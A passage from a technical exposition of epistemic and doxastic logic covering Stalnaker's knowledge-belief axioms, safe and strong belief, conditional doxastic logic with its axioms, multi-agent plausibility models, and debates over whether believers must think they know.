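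Generalized possibilistic logic describes only what the agent believes, so it cannot express that p is true but the agent does not believe it. In a chapter of *Logical Reasoning and Computation* (Cabalar, Diéguez and colleagues, 2016), Mohua Banerjee, Dubois, Lluis Godo and Prade add plain sentences to the language and evaluate each formula at a pair made up of the actual world and a possibility distribution. The corresponding logic without degrees is equivalent to KD45. If the actual world must be one the agent considers possible, the logic is equivalent to S5.

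## Knowledge, belief and several agents

Boutilier defined belief from a ranking of worlds. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, started from knowledge instead and arrived at the same formula.

### Belief as the possibility of knowledge

Let Kα mean "the agent knows α". Stalnaker assumes that knowledge obeys S4, so whatever the agent knows is true, and she knows that she knows it. Five more axioms connect knowledge with belief, as Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, set them out:

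| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Bα → ¬B¬α | She never believes both a sentence and its negation |
| Positive introspection | Bα → KBα | She knows what she believes |
| Negative introspection | ¬Bα → K¬Bα | She knows what she does not believe |
| Knowledge implies belief | Kα → Bα | She believes whatever she knows |
| Full belief | Bα → BKα | If she believes something, she believes that she knows it |

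From these axioms we can prove that Bα is equivalent to ¬K¬Kα, so an agent believes α exactly when she does not know that she does not know α.

1. BKα, by full belief.
2. ¬B¬Kα, by consistency.
3. ¬K¬Kα, because if she knew ¬Kα she would also believe it.

For the other direction, suppose that she does not believe α.

1. K¬Bα, by negative introspection.
2. K(¬Bα → ¬Kα), because the formula in brackets follows from "knowledge implies belief" and she knows every theorem.
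3. K¬Kα, from steps 1 and 2 by axiom K.

So if she does not know that she does not know α, she believes α.

We can now replace B with ¬K¬K everywhere. The consistency axiom becomes ¬K¬Kα → K¬K¬α, which is axiom .2. Knowledge therefore obeys S4.2, and Stalnaker shows that belief obeys KD45. Positive introspection is redundant. Substituting Kα for α in .2 gives ¬K¬KKα → K¬K¬Kα, and since KKα is equivalent to Kα, this is Bα → KBα.

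Wolfgang Lenzen had already defended S4.2 as the logic of knowledge in the late 1970s and defined conviction as ¬K¬K. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (Gamboa Guzman and Rozier, 2024) uses a proof assistant to check that S4.2 is sound and complete for reflexive and transitive orders in which, for any two worlds accessible from the same world, some world is accessible from both. This last condition made the work harder than for logics such as S4, because the proof has to construct that common world. The proof allows countably many agents. The paper formalizes only the part of the language without the belief operator B, but every sentence about belief translates into that part.

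If we read the box of CO as K, it satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms, and ¬K¬Kα becomes ◇□α. In a connected order, ◇□α is true at every world if □α is true at any, as we saw with Kratzer's stronger condition, so ◇□α is equivalent to Boutilier's [some]□α.

### Why knowledge cannot obey S5 here

Computer scientists and economists commonly assume that knowledge obeys S5, which includes the axiom ¬Kα → K¬Kα. This axiom is equivalent to ¬K¬Kα → Kα. In Stalnaker's system the left side is equivalent to Bα, so the agent would know everything she believed, and none of her beliefs could be false.

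Dropping full belief prevents the collapse, but a milder problem remains because no one can be wrong in believing that she knows something. If she believes that she knows α, then by consistency and "knowledge implies belief" she does not know that she does not know α, so under S5 she knows α. Yet the person with the false belief about the bank thought she knew something and was wrong. Baltag and colleagues call this Voorbraak's paradox. Friedman and Halpern combine S5 knowledge with beliefs that can be false, so their system cannot include full belief, but it still has this problem.

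Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets offer a solution to what they call the "Paradox of the Perfect Believer" in a chapter of *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)* (Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008). They use two operators, one for fully introspective knowledge and one for a weaker attitude they call safe belief. CO already has both, as [all] and □.

### What new information can overturn

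If [all]α is true for a CO-agent, the agent believes α on every supposition, including false ones, so no revision can remove the belief. The converse also holds, because ¬α ⇒ α is equivalent to [all]α. The [all] operator obeys S5 and describes a very demanding kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) instead reads it as "the agent has the information that α".

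□α is true at the actual world w exactly when the agent would still believe α after learning any truth. If □α is true at w and β is any sentence true at w, then w is a witness for β ⇒ α, so the agent would still believe α after learning β.

Now suppose □α is false at w. Then ¬□α is a truth that would defeat the belief. A witness for ¬□α ⇒ α would have to see a world where α is false. That world sees itself, so ¬□α is true there too, and the witness would require α to be true there. But α is false there, so the conditional has no witness. The argument does not assume that there are most plausible worlds.

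In the five-world model, suppose the actual world is (a, ¬s, ¬e), where the person is an adult with no job who is not a graduate student. The agent's belief in ¬s is true but not safe. If the agent learned that the person was an adult without a job, it would be left with two equally plausible worlds, and the person is a student in only one of them, so it would suspend judgement about s. Its belief in s → ¬e is safe, because s → ¬e is true at all four worlds accessible from (a, ¬s, ¬e).

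True information can even reverse a true belief. Smets's lecture slides *Dynamic Epistemic and Doxastic Logics* give the example of Professor Albert Winestein, who is both a genius and drunk. He feels that he is a genius, and he knows that he must be either a genius or drunk. He does not feel drunk, so he believes that he is a sober genius. If he learned that he was drunk, he would attribute the feeling of genius to the drink and wrongly conclude that he was not a genius.

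| Level | World |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | sober genius |
| 1 | drunk, not a genius |
| 2 (actual) | drunk genius |

Winestein's belief that he is a genius is true, but a reliable blood test would move him to level 1, where he would believe that he is not a genius. The belief is therefore not safe. This also follows because a world where the belief is false is accessible from the actual world.

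Winestein nevertheless believes that his belief is safe, because Bα and B□α are equivalent. If "he thinks he knows that he is a genius" means that he believes he has a safe belief, then he can be wrong, and the paradox disappears. Safe belief satisfies T and 4 but not 5, so an agent who lacks a safe belief may not realize that he lacks it.

Smets also defines strong belief, which an agent has in α if α is possible and every α-world is strictly more plausible than every ¬α-world. The agent then gives up α only if it learns something it knows to be incompatible with α. Her example is the presumption of innocence, under which jurors should keep believing that the defendant is innocent until the evidence rules it out. In CO we can write strong belief in α as [some]α ∧ [all](α → □α). The second conjunct is the formula Boutilier used to protect the rule that a department has only one chair. Strong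 beliefs can be false, as is Winestein's strong belief that he is sober.

### Is safe belief knowledge?

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge is justified true belief that no further truth would defeat. Safe belief is an idealized version of this, without a separate justification condition. Stalnaker studied safe belief but did not accept it as an account of knowledge, because in a connected order it obeys S4.3, which is stronger than S4.2, the logic he defends.

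An example shows what the extra strength rules out. Nora reads in the newspaper that the museum is open today and hears from a friend that the zoo is open, and she believes both. The two sources are independent. If only the friend is right, it seems that she still knows that the zoo is open, and if only the newspaper is right, it seems that she still knows that the museum is open.

In a connected order, Nora's true belief cannot be safe both when only the museum is open and when only the zoo is. Suppose the world where only the museum is open is at least as plausible as the world where only the zoo is. If only the zoo is open, Nora could learn the truth that exactly one of the two is open, and she would then no longer believe that it is the zoo. So her belief about the zoo is not safe. If the zoo world is more plausible, the same argument shows that her belief about the museum is not safe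 when only the museum is open.

Baltag and colleagues reply that the objection applies to connectedness, not to the idea that knowledge is undefeated belief. In their topological semantics, an agent knows α if some true piece of evidence entails α. They prove that this kind of knowledge, whose logic is S4.2, coincides with undefeated true belief. In Nora's case, we can let the two worlds be incomparable. When she learns that exactly one place is open, she believes that the zoo is open if it is, and that the museum is open if it is.

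This gives the right verdicts about knowledge, but it makes Nora's beliefs after the news depend on which source was right, which she cannot tell. If she instead believes only what is true at all the most plausible remaining worlds, she suspends judgement in both cases, and neither belief was safe. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* points out that in an order with incomparable worlds, a safe belief must be true at every world that is not strictly less plausible than the actual one. Allowing incomparable worlds therefore answers the objection only if we also change how belief responds to evidence.

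### Conditional doxastic logic

Safe belief depends on what the agent would believe on learning new information, and we can also build the whole theory from such conditional beliefs. Oliver Board did this for several agents in 2004. *Conditional Doxastic Models* (Baltag and Smets, 2006) gave a complete logic of conditional belief and showed that its models are equivalent to an epistemic version of AGM revision. Logicians now call this conditional doxastic logic. Its basic formula is "conditional on α, the agent believes β", usually written with α as a superscript on B.

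The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the formula as follows, in CO's notation:

[some]α → [some](α ∧ □(α → β)).

Since ¬[some]α is [all]¬α, this is Boutilier's 1991 definition of α ⇒ β, written as an implication. The only difference is that the encyclopedia requires every non-empty set of worlds in a model to have most plausible members, and Boutilier does not.

*Revisable Justified Belief* gives a more general truth condition that also covers orders with incomparable worlds. Every world with an accessible α-world must have one from which all accessible α-worlds satisfy β. This is equivalent to the conditional that Boutilier and Becher used in CT4O, so the two traditions also agree on the general case.

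We can therefore state the axioms with ⇒. The paper gives these, in addition to classical logic:

| Axiom | Counterpart or meaning |
|---|---|
| (α ⇒ (β → γ)) → ((α ⇒ β) → (α ⇒ γ)) | axiom K under the supposition α |
| α ⇒ α | Reflexivity |
| (α ⇒ ⊥) → ((α ∧ β) ⇒ ⊥) | if α is impossible, so is α ∧ β |
| ¬(α ⇒ ¬β) → ((α ⇒ γ) → ((α ∧ β) ⇒ γ)) | Rational Monotony |
| ((α ∧ β) ⇒ γ) → (α ⇒ (β → γ)) | the rule S |
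| ((α ∧ β) ⇒ γ) → ((β ∧ α) ⇒ γ) | the order of the conjuncts does not matter |
| (α ⇒ γ) → (β ⇒ (α ⇒ γ)) | no supposition changes which conditional beliefs the agent has |
| ¬(α ⇒ γ) → (β ⇒ ¬(α ⇒ γ)) | nor which ones it lacks |
| (α ⇒ ⊥) → ¬α | the agent never treats the actual world as impossible |

The rules are modus ponens and the step from a theorem β to α ⇒ β. Left Logical Equivalence is not listed because it is derivable. The paper avoids taking it as basic so that every conditional belief has a step-by-step justification, since replacing an antecedent with an equivalent one may hide a long proof.

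Knowledge can be defined with the conditional. "The agent knows α", written Kα, abbreviates ¬α ⇒ ⊥, "conditional on ¬α, the agent believes a contradiction". An agent that knows α refuses to revise by ¬α because there is no ¬α-world to move to. Kα is thus the same as [all]α, and the S5 axioms for it follow from the table. The last axiom, with ¬α for α, gives Kα → α. For positive introspection, suppose Kα. By the seventh axiom, the agent believes Kα under any supposition, so ¬Kα ⇒ Kα. Combined with ¬Kα ⇒ ¬Kα, which holds by reflexivity, this gives ¬Kα ⇒ ⊥, which is KKα. The proof of negative introspection (axiom 5 of S5) is the same, with the eighth axiom in place of the seventh.

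### Beliefs about how things were

Reflexivity (α ⇒ α) looks wrong for Moorean sentences, which no agent can come to believe. For example, someone might truthfully tell Winestein, "You are drunk, but you don't believe it." Reflexivity requires him to believe this sentence on the supposition that it is true.

Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014), in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision*, resolve this by distinguishing what an agent would believe, after learning α, about how things stood before from what the agent would believe about how things stand now. The conditional α ⇒ β describes the first, so Winestein can accept that he was drunk and did not believe he was. Describing the second requires a model with a new ranking. They argue that Krister Segerberg and others were wrong to require agents to believe whatever they had just learned, in its present-tense meaning, even when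 it concerned their own beliefs.

For plain facts the two questions have the same answer. In *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, Demey (2010) lists laws that reduce beliefs after a public and fully trusted announcement to conditional beliefs before it. If β contains no modal operators, the agent believes β after a true announcement of α exactly when α ⇒ β was true beforehand. No such law can be stated with unconditional beliefs alone, since two agents with the same unconditional beliefs may respond differently to the same announcement.

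### One order for each agent

In a model with several agents, each agent has her own plausibility order. The worlds she cannot rule out form a group, and her order is connected within each group but never relates worlds in different groups, so each group is a small CO-model. "Agent i knows α" means that α is true at every world in i's group containing the actual world, so knowledge replaces [all]. Belief and conditional belief are defined as before, but only over the worlds in that group.

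The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two agents, here called Lena and Ivo. Both know that Ivo is an expert on whether p is true. He announces that p is true. Lena trusts him and comes to believe p, although she does not rule out that he is mistaken or lying. In fact he is lying, and p is false. Neither has any information about a second sentence, q, which is true.

| World | Lena's level | Ivo's group |
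|---|---|---|
| p, q | 0 | first |
| p, ¬q | 0 | first |
| ¬p, q (actual) | 1 | second |
| ¬p, ¬q | 1 | second |

All four worlds are in one group for Lena. Ivo has two groups because he can tell whether p is true, and within each group he finds both worlds equally plausible.

At the actual world, Ivo's group contains only ¬p-worlds, so he knows ¬p. Lena's most plausible worlds are the two where p is true. At those worlds Ivo's group contains only p-worlds, so he believes p. Lena therefore mistakenly believes both that p is true and that Ivo believes p. Ivo knows about both mistakes, since she makes them at each of the two worlds in his group.

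Lena knows that Ivo knows whether p is true, because this holds at all four worlds. Her conditional beliefs also cover what Ivo knows if p is false. If she learned ¬p, she would base her beliefs on the worlds on level 1 and conclude that Ivo had known ¬p all along.

For a single agent, beliefs about beliefs added no information, because Bα had the same truth value at every world. With several agents, each agent's beliefs are constant only within her groups of worlds. "Ivo believes p" is true at two of the worlds in Lena's group and false at the other two, so she can be mistaken or undecided about it, as about any other fact. She still has full insight into her own beliefs.

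The encyclopedia axiomatizes these models with S5 for each agent's knowledge, S4 for each agent's safe belief, the principle that knowledge implies safe belief, and one further axiom, in which □ is the same agent's safe belief:

K(□α → β) ∨ K(□β → α).

If this were false, the agent's group would contain a world u with □α and ¬β and a world v with □β and ¬α. One of them would have to see the other, by the same comparability that caused trouble for Nora. If u saw v, α would be true at v, and if v saw u, β would be true at u. Either case is a contradiction.

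Demey's models are more permissive because an agent's plausibility order may also vary from world to world. An agent can therefore be unsure of her own order, as in Friedman and Halpern's system, but her beliefs about her own beliefs are then reliable only under further conditions.

### Must believers think that they know?

Full belief is the most disputed of Stalnaker's axioms. In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016) point out that people often say things like "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure." Such speakers believe that Mary is in her office but don't believe that they know it. Stalnaker can reply that his axiom concerns certainty, such as someone's firm belief that nothing travels faster than light.

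Bjorndahl and Özgün think that a problem remains even for certainty. Suppose that knowing something means having evidence that entails it. For example, a card player who holds three aces knows that her opponent does not hold two. On this reading, knowledge plausibly implies belief, but the full belief axiom is doubtful, because someone can be certain of α without being certain that she has evidence that guarantees it. Suppose instead that "knows α" means only that evidence for α exists, whether or not she has it. Then someone who is certain of α can reasonably be certain that such evidence exists, but knowledge no longer implies belief, since undiscovered evidence need not convince anyone. They conclude that Stalnaker's two axioms seem plausible together only because "knows" changes its meaning between them.

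Their remedy is to use separate operators. In the system of Bjorndahl and Özgün, K stands for knowledge from evidence in hand and obeys S5, □ stands for what the agent could come to know and obeys S4, and whatever she knows is knowable. Full belief becomes Bα → B□α: if she is certain of α, she is certain that α is knowable. To define belief from the other two operators they need two more principles:

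- Weak factivity, Bα → ◇α: if she believes α, then it is not knowable that α is false.
- Confident belief, B(□α ∨ □¬□α): she is certain that either α is knowable or it is knowable that α is not.

Suppose she believes α. Then she believes □α, and by introspection she knows that she does. Weak factivity then gives K◇□α. Conversely, suppose K◇□α. Then she believes ◇□α, which rules out the second half of confident belief, so she believes □α and therefore α. Believing α is therefore equivalent to K◇□α. Replacing K with [all] gives [all]◇□α, the definition that kept belief consistent when some worlds were incomparable.

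Weak factivity is hard to accept if □ means "knowable". Nora may believe that the museum is open when a notice on its door, which she has not seen, would show her that it is closed. The principle implies that no such evidence exists. The formula is harmless if □ means safe belief, because an agent that believes α cannot safely believe ¬α. Bjorndahl and Özgün also study weaker logics that omit weak factivity, confident belief, or both, and prove them complete for new topological models. In these logics, belief can no longer be defined from knowledge and knowability, so it has to be a basic notion.
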